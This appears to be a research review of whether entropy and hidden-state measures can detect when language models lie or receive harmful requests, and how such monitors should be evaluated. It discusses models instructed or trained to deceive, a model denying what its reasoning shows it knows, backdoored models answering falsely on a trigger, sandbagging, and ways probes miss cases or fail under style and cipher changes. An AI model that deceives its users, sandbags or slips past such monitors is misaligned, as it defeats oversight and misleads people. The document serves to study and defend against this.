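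## Do entropy and spread show when a model is deceiving?

Prediction entropy differs between lies and honest answers in some models, but the difference can be in either direction and is usually too small to show whether a particular answer is a lie. In one small study, hidden states were more spread out for the lie in every pair of answers, though the prompts also differed. Most of this evidence comes from models that researchers told to lie.

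### Where the hypothesis comes from

The idea that lying raises prediction entropy comes in large part from Dombrowski and Corlouer's *An Information Theoretic Study of Lying in LLMs*. They gave a model unfinished statements and told it to complete them either truthfully or falsely. They kept only the statements for which the model produced both a correct and a false completion, and applied the logit lens at every layer to the last token before the completion.

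In the main experiment, with Zephyr 7B, entropy in the middle and later layers was lower for true completions than for false ones. When the model told the truth, the probability of the chosen word also rose in earlier layers and ended higher. Two Llama chat models showed a similar pattern. These results fit the cognitive-load hypothesis, since the model seemed to settle on a true answer sooner than on a false one.

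Dombrowski and Corlouer themselves raise a simpler explanation, which is that a question usually has more false answers than true ones. Suppose a truthful model gives "Paris" a probability of 90% and divides the rest evenly among ten other cities. Its entropy is 0.56 nats. If a lying model chooses evenly among those ten other cities, its entropy is 2.30 nats, even without any extra computation. An honest completion of "One city in France is" would also have high entropy, so a fairer test would compare lies with true answers to open-ended prompts like this one.

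The difference was much weaker on a dataset where the model gave fewer correct completions. The researchers suggest the model was less certain of the truth there, which would raise the entropy of its honest answers too. They describe the whole analysis as exploratory, with descriptive statistics and no hypothesis tests.

### Do deception probes only read entropy?

If lies have higher entropy, a deception probe might only be measuring entropy. It would then flag honest answers that the model is unsure about and miss lies that it states with certainty. Kumar calls this the entropy-proxy hypothesis and tested it on four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters.

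The tests used three datasets, each with a different kind of deception. In the first, a system prompt (an instruction placed before the conversation) told the model to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. The second had role-play scenarios that required a character to deceive, and the third came from MASK, the benchmark in which answers contradict an estimate of the model's belief. For each model and dataset, Kumar trained a probe on the hidden state of the response's last token.

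Kumar fixed the predictions before collecting the data. If the probes were reading entropy, their scores should have a correlation above 0.8 with it, and removing entropy from the hidden states should lower AUROC by more than 0.10. The removal is called residualisation. In its standard linear form, it has four steps:

1. Measure the hidden state h and the prediction entropy H for each response.
2. For each entry hₖ of the hidden state, find the line that best predicts it from entropy: hₖ ≈ aₖ + bₖH.
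3. Subtract the prediction, which leaves the residual rₖ = hₖ − (aₖ + bₖH). The residual has no linear correlation with entropy.
4. Train a new probe on the residuals and compare its AUROC with that of the original probe.

The invented example below shows two entries of a hidden state before and after the removal.

| Response | Entropy | Entry A | A after removal | Entry B | B after removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
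| Honest | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Honest | 3 | 6 | 0 | 3 | −3 |
| Lie | 2 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| Lie | 4 | 8 | 0 | 9 | 1 |

Entry A is always twice the entropy. It separates lies from honest answers with an AUROC of 0.75, but the removal leaves nothing of it, so its AUROC falls to 0.5. Entry B also rises with entropy but contains separate information about lying. Its AUROC is 1.0 before and after the removal.

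Kumar's probes behaved like entry B. After the removal, AUROC fell by at most 0.004 across the 12 combinations of model and dataset. The lowest AUROC was then 0.971, for role-play in the 4-billion-parameter model, up from 0.969.

The correlations were also well below 0.8. The largest was −0.454, for the smallest model on MASK, and even this doesn't suggest that the probe was reading entropy. In that case, the average entropy of deceptive answers was 0.98 standard deviations below that of honest ones. A perfect detector that gave every lie one score and every honest answer another would have a correlation with entropy of about

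r = d / √(d² + 4) = −0.98 / √(0.98² + 4) = −0.44

where d is the difference in standard deviations. Kumar used rank correlation, so the comparison is only approximate, but the observed value is about what one would expect from any accurate detector when the groups differ this much in entropy.

The test is weak in 8 of the 12 combinations, where entropy was between 10.7 and 11.9 nats. An entropy of 11 nats is equivalent to an even choice among about 60,000 tokens, so the logit lens was recovering almost no prediction at those layers, and entropy could not explain much there. The other four combinations are more informative, but the removal had little effect in those too, and AUROC stayed above 0.995.

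Residualisation also removes only linear relationships, and a probe that has lost one source of information may use another. A small fall in AUROC therefore shows that a probe can work nearly as well without entropy, but the original probe may still have used it. Together with the low correlations, though, the small fall is good evidence that these probes did not simply detect entropy.

### Is entropy itself a sign of lying?

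A probe might not use entropy even if entropy were a useful sign of deception, so the raw entropies should be checked separately. The table shows Kumar's average entropies, in nats, for two of the datasets.

| Model | Factual questions, honest | Factual questions, deceptive | MASK, honest | MASK, deceptive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1B | 11.00 | 11.01 | 4.31 | 2.84 |
| 4B | 2.40 | 3.02 | 11.25 | 10.98 |
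| 12B | 4.68 | 4.43 | 11.74 | 11.79 |
| 27B | 0.21 | 0.09 | 11.14 | 10.98 |

On factual questions, deceptive answers had higher entropy in the 4B model and lower entropy in the 27B model, and both differences were statistically significant. On MASK, deceptive answers had lower entropy in three models and higher entropy in the 12B model. The role-play differences were tiny in every model except the largest.

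If we assume that entropy is normally distributed with the same variance in both groups, we can estimate its AUROC as a detector as Φ(d/√2). The largest difference, for the 1B model on MASK, gives an AUROC of 0.76 if low entropy counts as suspicious. For the 4B model on factual questions, the AUROC is 0.63 if high entropy counts as suspicious, but the same rule gives only 0.42 for the 27B model. Someone using entropy would have to know in advance whether high or low values are suspicious for a particular model and kind of lie.

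Kumar measured entropy at the layer where each probe worked best, which may explain some of the reversal. For factual questions, the best layer was 33 of 34 in the 4B model and 27 of 62 in the 27B model. A comparison at similar relative depths would be fairer.

Kumar's results also don't directly contradict those of Dombrowski and Corlouer, who measured entropy just before the model answered. Kumar measured it after the last token of the response, when the model has already told the lie and may only have to predict the end of the text. Entropy at the end of a response is evidently not a consistent sign of deception, but the first word of the answer is still a better place to measure it.

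### What the probes detect instead

On the factual questions, Kumar's probes reached an AUROC of 0.998 to 1.000, but they may have been detecting the instruction to lie. Between 29% and 41% of the answers labelled deceptive were failed lies that still contained the correct answer. The probes separated these from honest answers about as well as they did successful lies. The AUROCs for failed and successful lies were 0.999 and 0.998 in the 4B model, and 0.998 and 1.000 in the 27B model.

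The labels are not fully reliable, because Kumar checked only whether the response contained the expected answer word for word. One answer that correctly placed the musical *South Pacific* in World War II counted as a successful lie, since the expected answer was "WWII". Such errors would have to be very common to explain why the scores are nearly identical.

Kumar notes that the probes might be detecting an intention to deceive that the model failed to carry out. A simpler explanation is that they are detecting the system prompt, since attention heads can copy information from it to the last token. A classifier that only counted words in the text scored about 0.48 to 0.56, so the wording of the answers carried little of the signal. The probes also reached 0.98 within the first fifth of the layers, before the model had done most of its processing.

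Probes trained on one kind of deception mostly failed on the others. In the 27B model, the probe for factual questions scored 0.147 on MASK, so it rated the honest answer as more deceptive in 85% of pairs. The role-play probe scored 0.854 on MASK in the 4B model but 0.222 in the 27B model.

Kumar found that retraining the probes at a layer suited to the new dataset didn't help on average, and concluded that different kinds of deception occupy different directions. This check deserves some caution because its starting average for the 27B model is 0.602, when it should match the average of the six transfer results, which is 0.418.

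The probes were also sensitive to style. Kumar added an instruction such as "Respond entirely in the style of a pirate" to both the honest and the deceptive system prompts. Averaged over eight styles, the AUROC of the probe for factual questions fell to 0.759 in the 4B model and 0.485 in the 27B model. When Kumar trained new probes on four of the styles and tested them on the other four, they had AUROCs of 0.979 and 0.983.

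Kumar attributes the failure in the 27B model entirely to narrow training data, but varied training explains only part of the recovery. The new experiment also switched from layer 27 to layer 34, where a probe without varied training already scored 0.921 on the four test styles, compared with 0.485 for the original probe at layer 27. Most of the improvement therefore came from something other than varied training, probably the change of layer.

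Every deceptive prompt in the style experiment began with the same instruction to give a false answer. Even a probe trained on varied styles could therefore learn to recognise that instruction rather than deception itself.

### Entropy when nobody asks for a lie

*Confidently Deceptive* (Asad, Obadinma and colleagues, 2026) studied deception in Qwen3-32B, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4.7-Flash, with and without an instruction to give false answers. Another model classified each response as deceptive or not based on its reasoning and answer, and these labels agreed well with those of human annotators.

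One dataset, ThoughtCrime, presents ethically difficult choices. The judge flagged at most 1% of responses when the researchers gave neutral instructions, and 64% to 100% when they asked for a false answer. Prediction entropy, averaged over the whole response, rose by 0.16 to 0.23 nats in GPT-OSS and 0.04 to 0.08 in GLM. It fell by 0.06 to 0.14 nats in Qwen, though the smallest fall could be due to chance. Asad and colleagues conclude that the direction of the change depends on the model and is not a shared signature of deception.

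These averages include the model's reasoning and its answers to questions about its own confidence, so they could hide a larger change at the false statement. But a simple monitor would also average over the whole response.

Two other datasets, DeceptionBench and MASK, put models under pressure or give them conflicting incentives. The judge flagged 8% to 57% of responses even though nobody had asked for a false answer. For these responses, Asad and colleagues measured the average probability of the tokens the model chose. Like TokenSAR, this score is related to prediction entropy but not identical to it. The table compares it with a second score, the model's own rating of how likely its answer was to be true. Low values count as suspicious for both.

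| Model | Dataset | AUROC, token probability | AUROC, reported belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | DeceptionBench | 0.603 | 0.884 |
| Qwen3-32B | MASK | 0.608 | 0.864 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | DeceptionBench | 0.754 | 0.600 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | DeceptionBench | 0.522 | 0.716 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | MASK | 0.737 | 0.825 |

All the token-probability scores are above 0.5, which gives some support to the idea that models are less certain when they deceive. The effect is weak, and the highest score comes from only 33 deceptive responses. The deceptive and honest responses also came from different scenarios. A scenario that encourages a model to deceive may be harder to write about, which would lower token probability even if deception itself had no effect. Asking the model how likely its answer was to be true worked better in four of the five comparisons and required no access to its internals.

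Another experiment suggests that low token probability can reveal false answers that are not lies. Asad and colleagues examined backdoored models, which other researchers had trained to answer yes-or-no questions falsely after a trigger such as a morning timestamp. In five of six combinations of model and trigger, token probability separated these false answers from correct ones, with AUROCs up to 0.98. Yet some of the models gave their false answers high belief ratings, averaging 0.84 and 0.87 in two cases, as if the training had changed what they took to be true.

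### Attention entropy and false answers

Kumar's and Asad's studies concern prediction entropy and related scores. The closest evidence on attention entropy comes from a study of truthfulness, *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026). It recorded attention entropy while four models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters answered 790 TruthfulQA questions.

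Attention entropy rose in all four models between the first and last fifth of the answer. The researchers interpret this as attention becoming more diffuse, but they did not normalise entropy for length. The table compares the rise with the increase in the maximum possible entropy, log n, calculated from average prompt and answer lengths.

| Model | Average answer length (tokens) | Rise in attention entropy | Rise in the maximum |
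| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 26 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 133 | 0.57 | 1.46 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 360 | 0.67 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 431 | 0.72 | 1.83 |

In every model, attention entropy rose by 38% to 44% of the rise in its maximum possible value, which grows with the length of the text. Length could therefore explain the whole pattern. The maximum for prediction entropy doesn't depend on length, because the vocabulary stays the same size. Prediction entropy fell in two models and rose in the other two.

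Adeseye and colleagues conclude that truthfulness emerges from the dynamics of entropy and attention. Their evidence is a comparison of four models. DeepSeek, for example, had the lowest prediction entropy and the largest share of best answers, while Gemma had the highest entropy and the most hallucinations. Four models can't establish a link between entropy and truthfulness, since they also differ in training, design and answer length. The entropy results also don't compare true and false answers from the same model, which a detector would have to tell apart.

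The study also shows that hidden-state measurements carry over poorly between models. The average length of a hidden state was 13 in Llama and 6,420 in Gemma. The variance across a vector's entries depends largely on its squared length, which was about 240,000 times as large in Gemma. That ratio doesn't account for the different number of entries in each model's vectors.

Even a perfect detector of false answers on TruthfulQA would not be a lie detector, because a model can give a false answer without lying. For example, a model that has learned from its training data that people use only 10% of their brains may repeat this without contradicting anything it represents as true.

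### Do hidden states spread out when a model lies?

The closest test of hidden-state spread comes from Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, a preprint that uses a measure called residual rank. Like the effective rank of the harm probes, it relies on singular value decomposition, here applied to the hidden states of all tokens at one layer. With σ as the size of each direction, in descending order, the residual rank is the share that lies outside the eight largest:

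R = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈) / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)

Nyoma averages R over layers. A high value means the hidden states are spread over many directions. Unlike variance across token positions, R doesn't depend on scale. Doubling the length of every hidden state would quadruple the variance but leave R unchanged.

In the main experiment, Nyoma asked three models simple factual questions, either directly or inside a story in which the model had to stay in character and give a wrong answer. The experiment included only facts that the model knew and then lied about. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 92 pairs. In Phi-3-mini, a Microsoft model, it averaged 0.117 for honest answers and 0.300 for lies. Hallucinations averaged 0.198, so uncertainty also seems to raise residual rank, though less than lying did.

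The story could explain the difference, because a longer and more varied prompt gives the hidden states more directions to occupy. R is always zero with eight tokens or fewer, because there are at most eight directions. If n tokens were spread equally over n directions, R would be 1 − 8/n, or 0.2 for 10 tokens and 0.6 for 20. Real hidden states are spread much less evenly, but Nyoma confirms that residual rank can rise with length.

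To control for length, Nyoma repeated the experiment on the smallest model and added copies of "Note:" to the honest prompts until they were as long as the lying ones. Residual rank for honest answers rose only from 0.160 to 0.179, well below the 0.238 for lies. Nyoma considers this enough to rule out length. But copies of the same word tend to have similar hidden states, so they add tokens without adding many new directions. A better control would put an honest answer in an equally long story.

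In another experiment, Nyoma tried to distinguish lying from being wrong by training two versions of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The first was trained to answer correctly unless the prompt contained the word "TRIGGER", and the second to give the same wrong answers to ordinary prompts. Residual rank was 0.165 for the first version's wrong answers and 0.077 for the second's. Nyoma attributes the gap to a conflict between the wrong answers and the correct ones the first version had learned. But only the first version's prompts contained the trigger word, and a few extra tokens could affect residual rank in prompts this short. Adding the trigger to the second version's prompts would have tested this.

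The best evidence comes from a bluffing game in which the model had to invent its own lie. Nyoma compared it with a cooperative version in which the model had to help a teammate. Residual rank was higher for the lie in all 24 pairs for Qwen2.5-7B and all 11 for Phi-3-mini. The prompts were similar in length, so length is a less likely explanation for the difference. But the bluffing prompt told the model to make the user believe something false, so residual rank might reflect that instruction, as Kumar's probes apparently did.

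Variance would be harder to interpret than residual rank. Asad and colleagues averaged the hidden states over each response and found that a few directions dominated the averages. The strongest direction tracked response length, so total variance across responses would mostly reflect length. They also compared deceptive and honest responses to the same scenario along 100 random directions, and the best 5% separated them with an AUROC of at least 0.73 in Qwen and 0.82 in GPT-OSS. Many properties of the hidden states therefore differ between deceptive and honest responses, so a difference in spread would not be special evidence of deception.

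### Strategic deception without an instruction

Researchers most want to detect models that deceive for their own ends, but such behaviour is hard to produce on demand. When Nyoma applied only social pressure, Qwen gave a false answer to 1 of 27 questions it could answer correctly. Kumar planned a dataset of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, but obtained at most one usable example per model.

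Researchers can also train a model to lie, so that the prompt contains no instruction to do so. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, made 13 such models at the UK AI Security Institute. One of them writes in its private reasoning that the user is female and adapts its French translations accordingly, but denies knowing the user's gender when asked. The reasoning is evidence that the model represents the user as female despite its denial.

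The researchers tested two probes and a classifier that uses the probabilities of the model's answers to follow-up questions. When they prompted ordinary models to lie, the median balanced accuracy of these detectors was 0.81 to 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. On the trained models, it fell to between 0.50 and 0.65. The drop could mean that the detectors had partly relied on the instruction to lie, but the additional training could also have changed the hidden states in ways that made detection harder. A judge that read the model's reasoning reached 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed their beliefs.

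*The Secret Agenda* (2025) tested 38 models in a game that players can win by lying about their faction, and all of them lied. The researchers then examined internal features whose automatically generated labels referred to deception, but these gave only a weak signal. In a separate insider-trading scenario, they could distinguish groups of responses by their overall activations, but not reliably enough for practical controls.

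In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), researchers first check that a model knows what a customer is entitled to, then measure how strongly its internal state favours "yes" over "no" on that entitlement. This signal was similar under honest and deceptive instructions when the customer asked the question, but lower under deceptive instructions at the moment of decision. Unlike entropy and variance, it tracks a particular fact, so it could help show whether an answer contradicts what the model represents as true.

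No published study seems to have tested attention entropy or hidden-state variance on strategic deception that the model wasn't instructed to carry out. The closest results are from Asad and colleagues, who used token probabilities, which describe the model's output, and from Nyoma's bluffing game, in which the model is told to deceive.

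## How useful would such a signal be as an alarm, and how should it be tested?

Harmful requests are probably rare in ordinary use, so a detector can do well in a test and still raise mostly false alarms in practice. None of the studies discussed here tested attention entropy or hidden-state variance on everyday traffic. Work on trained probes shows how large the problem is and what a fair test would need.

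### Rare harm and false alarms

Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and a detector catches 90% of the harmful ones. Out of 100,000 requests, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 90. The table shows how many of the 99,900 harmless requests it also flags at three false-alarm rates.

| False-alarm rate | Harmful requests caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
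| 5% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% |
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

If π is the share of requests that are harmful, T the share of these that the detector catches and F the false-alarm rate, then

share of correct alarms = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Many test sets hide this effect because about half of their prompts are harmful. On such a test set, 95% of the alarms from the detector in the first row would be correct.

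The same calculation applies to the best result for attention entropy. In the monitoring experiment for TERM, a defence that uses entropy as a control signal rather than an alarm, attention entropy flagged about 75% of jailbreaks and 5% of harmless prompts. If 1 request in 1,000 were a jailbreak, about 1.5% of the alarms would be correct. But those harmless prompts were hard negatives, so the false-alarm rate for ordinary requests could be quite different.

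Computer security has long had this problem. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), a study of detection rules, cites figures from a security centre that received 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01% were real attacks, or roughly 2 to 13 a day. Analysts can't stay attentive to rules that raise so many false alarms, so they add exceptions, and each exception narrows what a rule can detect.

*ADR* (2026) describes a company's detector for misuse of AI agents. Analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be correct and 49% to be false. The remaining 17% were correct about the activity, but nobody involved was malicious. Many of these came from the company's own security testers, whose requests had harmful content but no harmful intent.

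### Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

AUROC covers every threshold, including many that would flag far too many harmless prompts, so two detectors can have the same AUROC but perform very differently as alarms. Suppose detector A scores 90% of harmful prompts above every harmless one and places the rest at random among the harmless prompts. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. Detector B scores 5% of harmless prompts above every harmful one and the other 95% below, which also gives an AUROC of 0.95. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, detector A catches about 90% of harmful prompts and detector B catches none.

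A more useful measure is the share of harmful prompts a detector catches at a false-alarm rate chosen in advance. Researchers set the threshold so that, say, 1% of a separate set of harmless prompts exceed it. They leave it unchanged for the test, because adjusting it on the test data would make the result look better than it is. *TRACE* (2026), which presents a detector for harmful answers, uses this procedure in some of its tests, with a limit of 5%.

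Llorente-Saguer's harm direction caught about 80% of harmful prompts at a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is good for a simple probe. But if 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, only about 7% of its alarms would be correct.

Very low false-alarm rates are hard to measure. If the true rate is 0.1%, a test with 3,000 harmless prompts has a 5% chance of producing no false alarms. Results at such strict thresholds can also be unstable. *SALLIE* (2026) compares hidden-state detectors for jailbreaks and prompt injections, most with thresholds that allow no more than 0.1% false alarms on validation data. In its text tests on Gemma 3, one detector had F1 scores of 0.939, 0.954 and 0.322 in three training runs that differed only in their random seed.

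F1 can also hide false alarms. In *OrgForge-IT* (2026), a benchmark for detecting employees who misuse their access, two language models had the same F1 of 0.80, but one had a false-alarm rate of 2.1% and flagged three people, while the other had a rate of 81.3% and flagged 41.

Researchers also have to state whether they count false alarms per call or per episode. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) tests a probe meant to warn when an AI agent is about to leak information. In episodes where the agent refused, the probe flagged 77 of 1,407 calls, a rate of 5.5%. But each episode contained many calls, so 30 of the 51 episodes had at least one false alarm. A detector that calculates attention entropy at every token would have the same problem, since a long answer gives it hundreds of chances to raise a false alarm.

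### A probe that needs more than one alarming phrase

In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce false alarms in streaming probes, which score a conversation token by token as the model writes. These probes often react to a few technical terms, so a harmless conversation about viruses can trigger them.

The probe scores each token and averages the scores over windows of 16 tokens. An earlier method, SWiM, put most of the training weight on the highest-scoring windows, so one alarming phrase could dominate. He et al. instead average the eight highest windows, so several must score high. They also add a training penalty when window scores vary a lot within a harmless conversation. This penalty uses the variance of the probe's scores across positions, not hidden-state variance, and is used to train the probe, not to signal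 harm.

In tests on biological weapons with Llama-3.1-8B, the new method raised AUROC from 97.40% to 98.21%. The paper also reports a 35.55% gain in detection at a 1% false-alarm rate, but its text doesn't give the two detection rates. The gain is probably in percentage points, because the same sentence reports a 16.80% gain in a related measure that rose from 65.35% to 82.15%, which is a difference of 16.80 points but a relative increase of 26%.

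A high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a probe will catch nearly all harmful conversations at a low false-alarm rate. The older probe had an AUROC of 97.40%, but on either reading of the gain, it missed at least a quarter of harmful conversations at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If the gain is 35.55 percentage points, the older probe caught at most 64.45% of them, since the new one can't catch more than 100%. If the gain is relative, the older probe caught at most 74%.

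The related measure, log-space AUROC, averages the detection rate over false-alarm rates from 0.1% to 10%, with equal weight on the ranges below and above 1%. Random guessing scores about 2%. On Llama, the new probe scored 96.00% when the harmless examples were ordinary conversations, but 68.29% when the harmful and harmless examples were both conversations about biology. A competing probe fell from 93.41% to 19.58%. The harmful conversations also differed between the two tests, so the change in harmless examples may not fully explain the drops.

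Some false alarms remained. For example, most of the probes flagged people asking for advice on *Plague Inc.*, a computer game about spreading a disease. He et al. also acknowledge that their probe does worse in professional conversations full of technical terms, so biologists would probably see more false alarms than most users.

The researchers also tested the probe on text encoded with five ciphers, such as one that swaps neighbouring letters. AUROC was only 61% to 64% at first. After they trained the model to read a cipher, without retraining the probe, AUROC rose to between 97.07% and 98.94%, close to the 99.90% for plain text. The probe therefore depends on what the model can decode, not on the characters. But this doesn't show that it detects intent, because a model that has deciphered a message also represents its vocabulary and topic. If the model couldn't read the text before training,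 something other than meaning, such as length, may separate the two groups slightly, which could explain the initial 61% to 64%.

### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured how much probes benefit from training on other prompts from the datasets they are tested on. The study covers 105,000 prompts from 18 public datasets, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections and ordinary text. The usual test draws training and test prompts from the same datasets. Fomin also left out one dataset at a time, trained a probe on the others and tested it on the one left out.

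| Model | AUROC, familiar datasets | AUROC, left-out datasets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so a probe can often get the right answer by recognising the source. Fomin trained a classifier to name the source, and it was right for 89% of prompts using Llama's hidden states and 96.6% using features that another network had extracted from them. Average accuracy still fell by 12.5 points on five datasets that contain both kinds of prompt, so the problem isn't limited to one-sided datasets.

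The left-out AUROC combines scores from 17 separately trained probes whose scores may be on different scales, so part of the drop could come from shifted scores rather than lost information about harm. A company using one fixed threshold would have trouble either way.

Results also varied widely between datasets and models. With Llama, the probe caught 98.9% of one collection of prompt injections, but with the smallest Qwen model it caught none. The Llama probe caught 43% of HarmBench's harmful requests. It wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless prompts in Dolly and 17% of a set of emails from the company Enron. At a stricter threshold, it caught 65% of plain harmful requests and 60% of jailbreaks, with an average false-alarm rate of 3.7%. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms at this threshold would be correct.

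Fomin tried seven standard ways of making classifiers less dependent on their training datasets, and none came close to closing the gap. Removing the directions that best identified the dataset lowered accuracy by 1.75 points on average, whereas removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect. Information about the dataset and about harm apparently overlaps in the hidden states, so it is hard to remove one without the other.

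### What deployment needs

A detector with many false alarms can still be useful if an alarm leads to a closer check instead of a refusal. Anthropic tested such a system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. A probe on the model's own activations sent about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier that uses more compute, and the whole system flagged 0.05% for refusal. If 1 request in 1,000 were harmful, at most 1.8% of the traffic the probe sent on would be harmful. That is no better than the first row of the table above, but it is acceptable because the second classifier checks that traffic.

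*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar arrangement, used at Google DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probe classified the clear cases and passed about 8% to a language model. The combination made fewer errors than either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

Attention entropy could in principle do the first check, but low compute alone would not justify using it. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe reading every layer of a medium-sized model needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters. Since the probe also needs little compute, entropy would have to be more accurate, more stable or easier to maintain than the probe.

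Measuring any of these signals requires access to the model while it runs. A company that serves its own model has this access. Its customers usually don't, though some services provide the probabilities needed to calculate prediction entropy at the last layer. Common fast implementations of attention never store the full set of attention weights, so measuring attention entropy may also require changes to the software. Fomin suggests that customers could run a smaller open model alongside the closed one and read its activations instead. This might work for harmful requests, but the cipher results suggest that the smaller model may not understand everything the larger one does. It would not work for deception, since one model's hidden states can't show what another model represents as true.

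Each model also needs its own calibration. The direction of a signal can differ between models, as it did for prediction entropy, and so can the best layer and threshold. With a poor threshold, a detector can rank examples well and still misclassify many of them. In *Run One, Get Two* (2026), a detector scored 3.2 F1 points lower than its competitor on one dataset, although the two ranked the examples about equally well.

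To set the threshold, a company needs a reference set that resembles its own traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of two earlier systems to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of conversations, but the systems refused only 0.073% and 0.038% of real traffic. With a different mismatch, they could have refused more than intended. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, so a reference set of short questions would be a poor guide to how the signal behaves when someone pastes in a long document.

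The reference set will also contain a few harmful requests. If 0.1% of its requests are harmful and the threshold is set to flag 0.1%, a perfect detector would flag only the harmful ones, so a threshold meant to allow some false alarms would allow none. Someone therefore has to check the highest-scoring requests by hand.

Further training can change the signal again, so the company would have to recalibrate the alarm after each update. After He and colleagues trained the model to read ciphers, their probe still ranked conversations well, but AUROC measures only this ranking and doesn't show whether the old threshold still fits. People who know how a detector works may also find ways to evade it.

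### A fair test

A fair test begins with matched prompts. The example below uses invented values of normalised attention entropy for four requests.

| Form | "How can I rob my neighbour's house without waking him?" | "How can I paint my neighbour's house without waking him?" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain question | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Same question inside a scene from a play | 0.72 | 0.70 |

The usual comparison, between a disguised harmful request and a plain harmless one, gives a difference of 0.14 here. Putting the request in a play accounts for 0.12 of that, and asking about robbery for only 0.02. Without the harmless version of the scene, researchers could wrongly conclude that entropy detects harm when it mostly detects role-play. The two questions also have the same number of words and much the same topic, which rules out a similar mistake about length or subject. Researchers should also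 check that the token counts match, because a model may split "rob" and "paint" differently.

Matched pairs are hard to write in large numbers, so the test should also include hard negatives, which are harmless requests that contain alarming words. They help reveal whether a detector is reacting to those words rather than to harm. The test should include ordinary requests too, with their false-alarm rate reported separately, because the rate on hard negatives doesn't measure how often typical users would be affected.

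If the detector runs while the model writes, the test should include some harmful answers that begin with a long harmless passage. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) reports that most unsafe answers become harmful near the start, so a detector can seem to respond to harm in the answer when it is only responding to the question.

Researchers should hold out whole datasets for testing, even for a fixed formula such as entropy, because the choice of layer, threshold and direction can still depend on particular datasets. Without held-out datasets, a detector that only identifies which dataset a prompt came from would appear to work on new kinds of harm.

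Researchers also have to choose the layer, and whether high or low values indicate harm, before the test. Suppose they measure a useless signal at 32 independent layers on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts. If they then pick the best layer and whichever direction looks better, they can expect an AUROC of about 0.64 by chance. Neighbouring layers are similar in practice, so the effect would be smaller, but the useless signal would still look weakly predictive.

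Real signals can have the same problem. *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* (2025) reports that on Guanaco-13B, perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, had an AUROC of 0.96 for one family of jailbreaks and 0.008 for another. Choosing the direction separately for each family would have made both results look excellent, even though no single rule could have caught both.

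The test should also include a detector that uses only prompt length and a classifier that uses only the text. If either does as well as entropy, there is no reason to look inside the model. The text classifier needs the same training data as the signal it is compared with, including the matched prompts. For prompt injection, Kale and Vishwanath trained a classifier on word counts with both their standard and their matched data. In a related check, *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUROC of probes from 1.0 to below 0.10. This shows that the probes depended strongly on vocabulary. But a pure loss of information would bring AUROC to about 0.5, so the remaining words must have led the probes to the wrong predictions.

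Even a signal that beats these baselines separately might only combine what they already measure. To check this, researchers can fit two models to the same training data. The first predicts harm from the prompt's length n and the text classifier's score t, and the second also uses the attention entropy H:

log-odds of harm = b₀ + b₁ log n + b₂t + b₃H

If the second model detects clearly more harmful prompts in the left-out datasets at the same false-alarm rate, entropy adds information beyond length and wording. The score t should come from a text classifier that was not trained on the prompt being scored. Otherwise t will look too reliable during fitting, and b₃ will be too small. A third model with a probe's score in place of H would show whether entropy is worth using when a probe is available.

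To test the signal on deception, researchers can compare a model's lies with its truthful answers to the same prompt, if it sometimes gives each. Because the prompt is the same, an instruction to lie or a longer story can't explain a difference in the signal. Researchers would still have to match the answers for length, and they could only measure the signal after the answers diverge, because the hidden states are identical up to that point.
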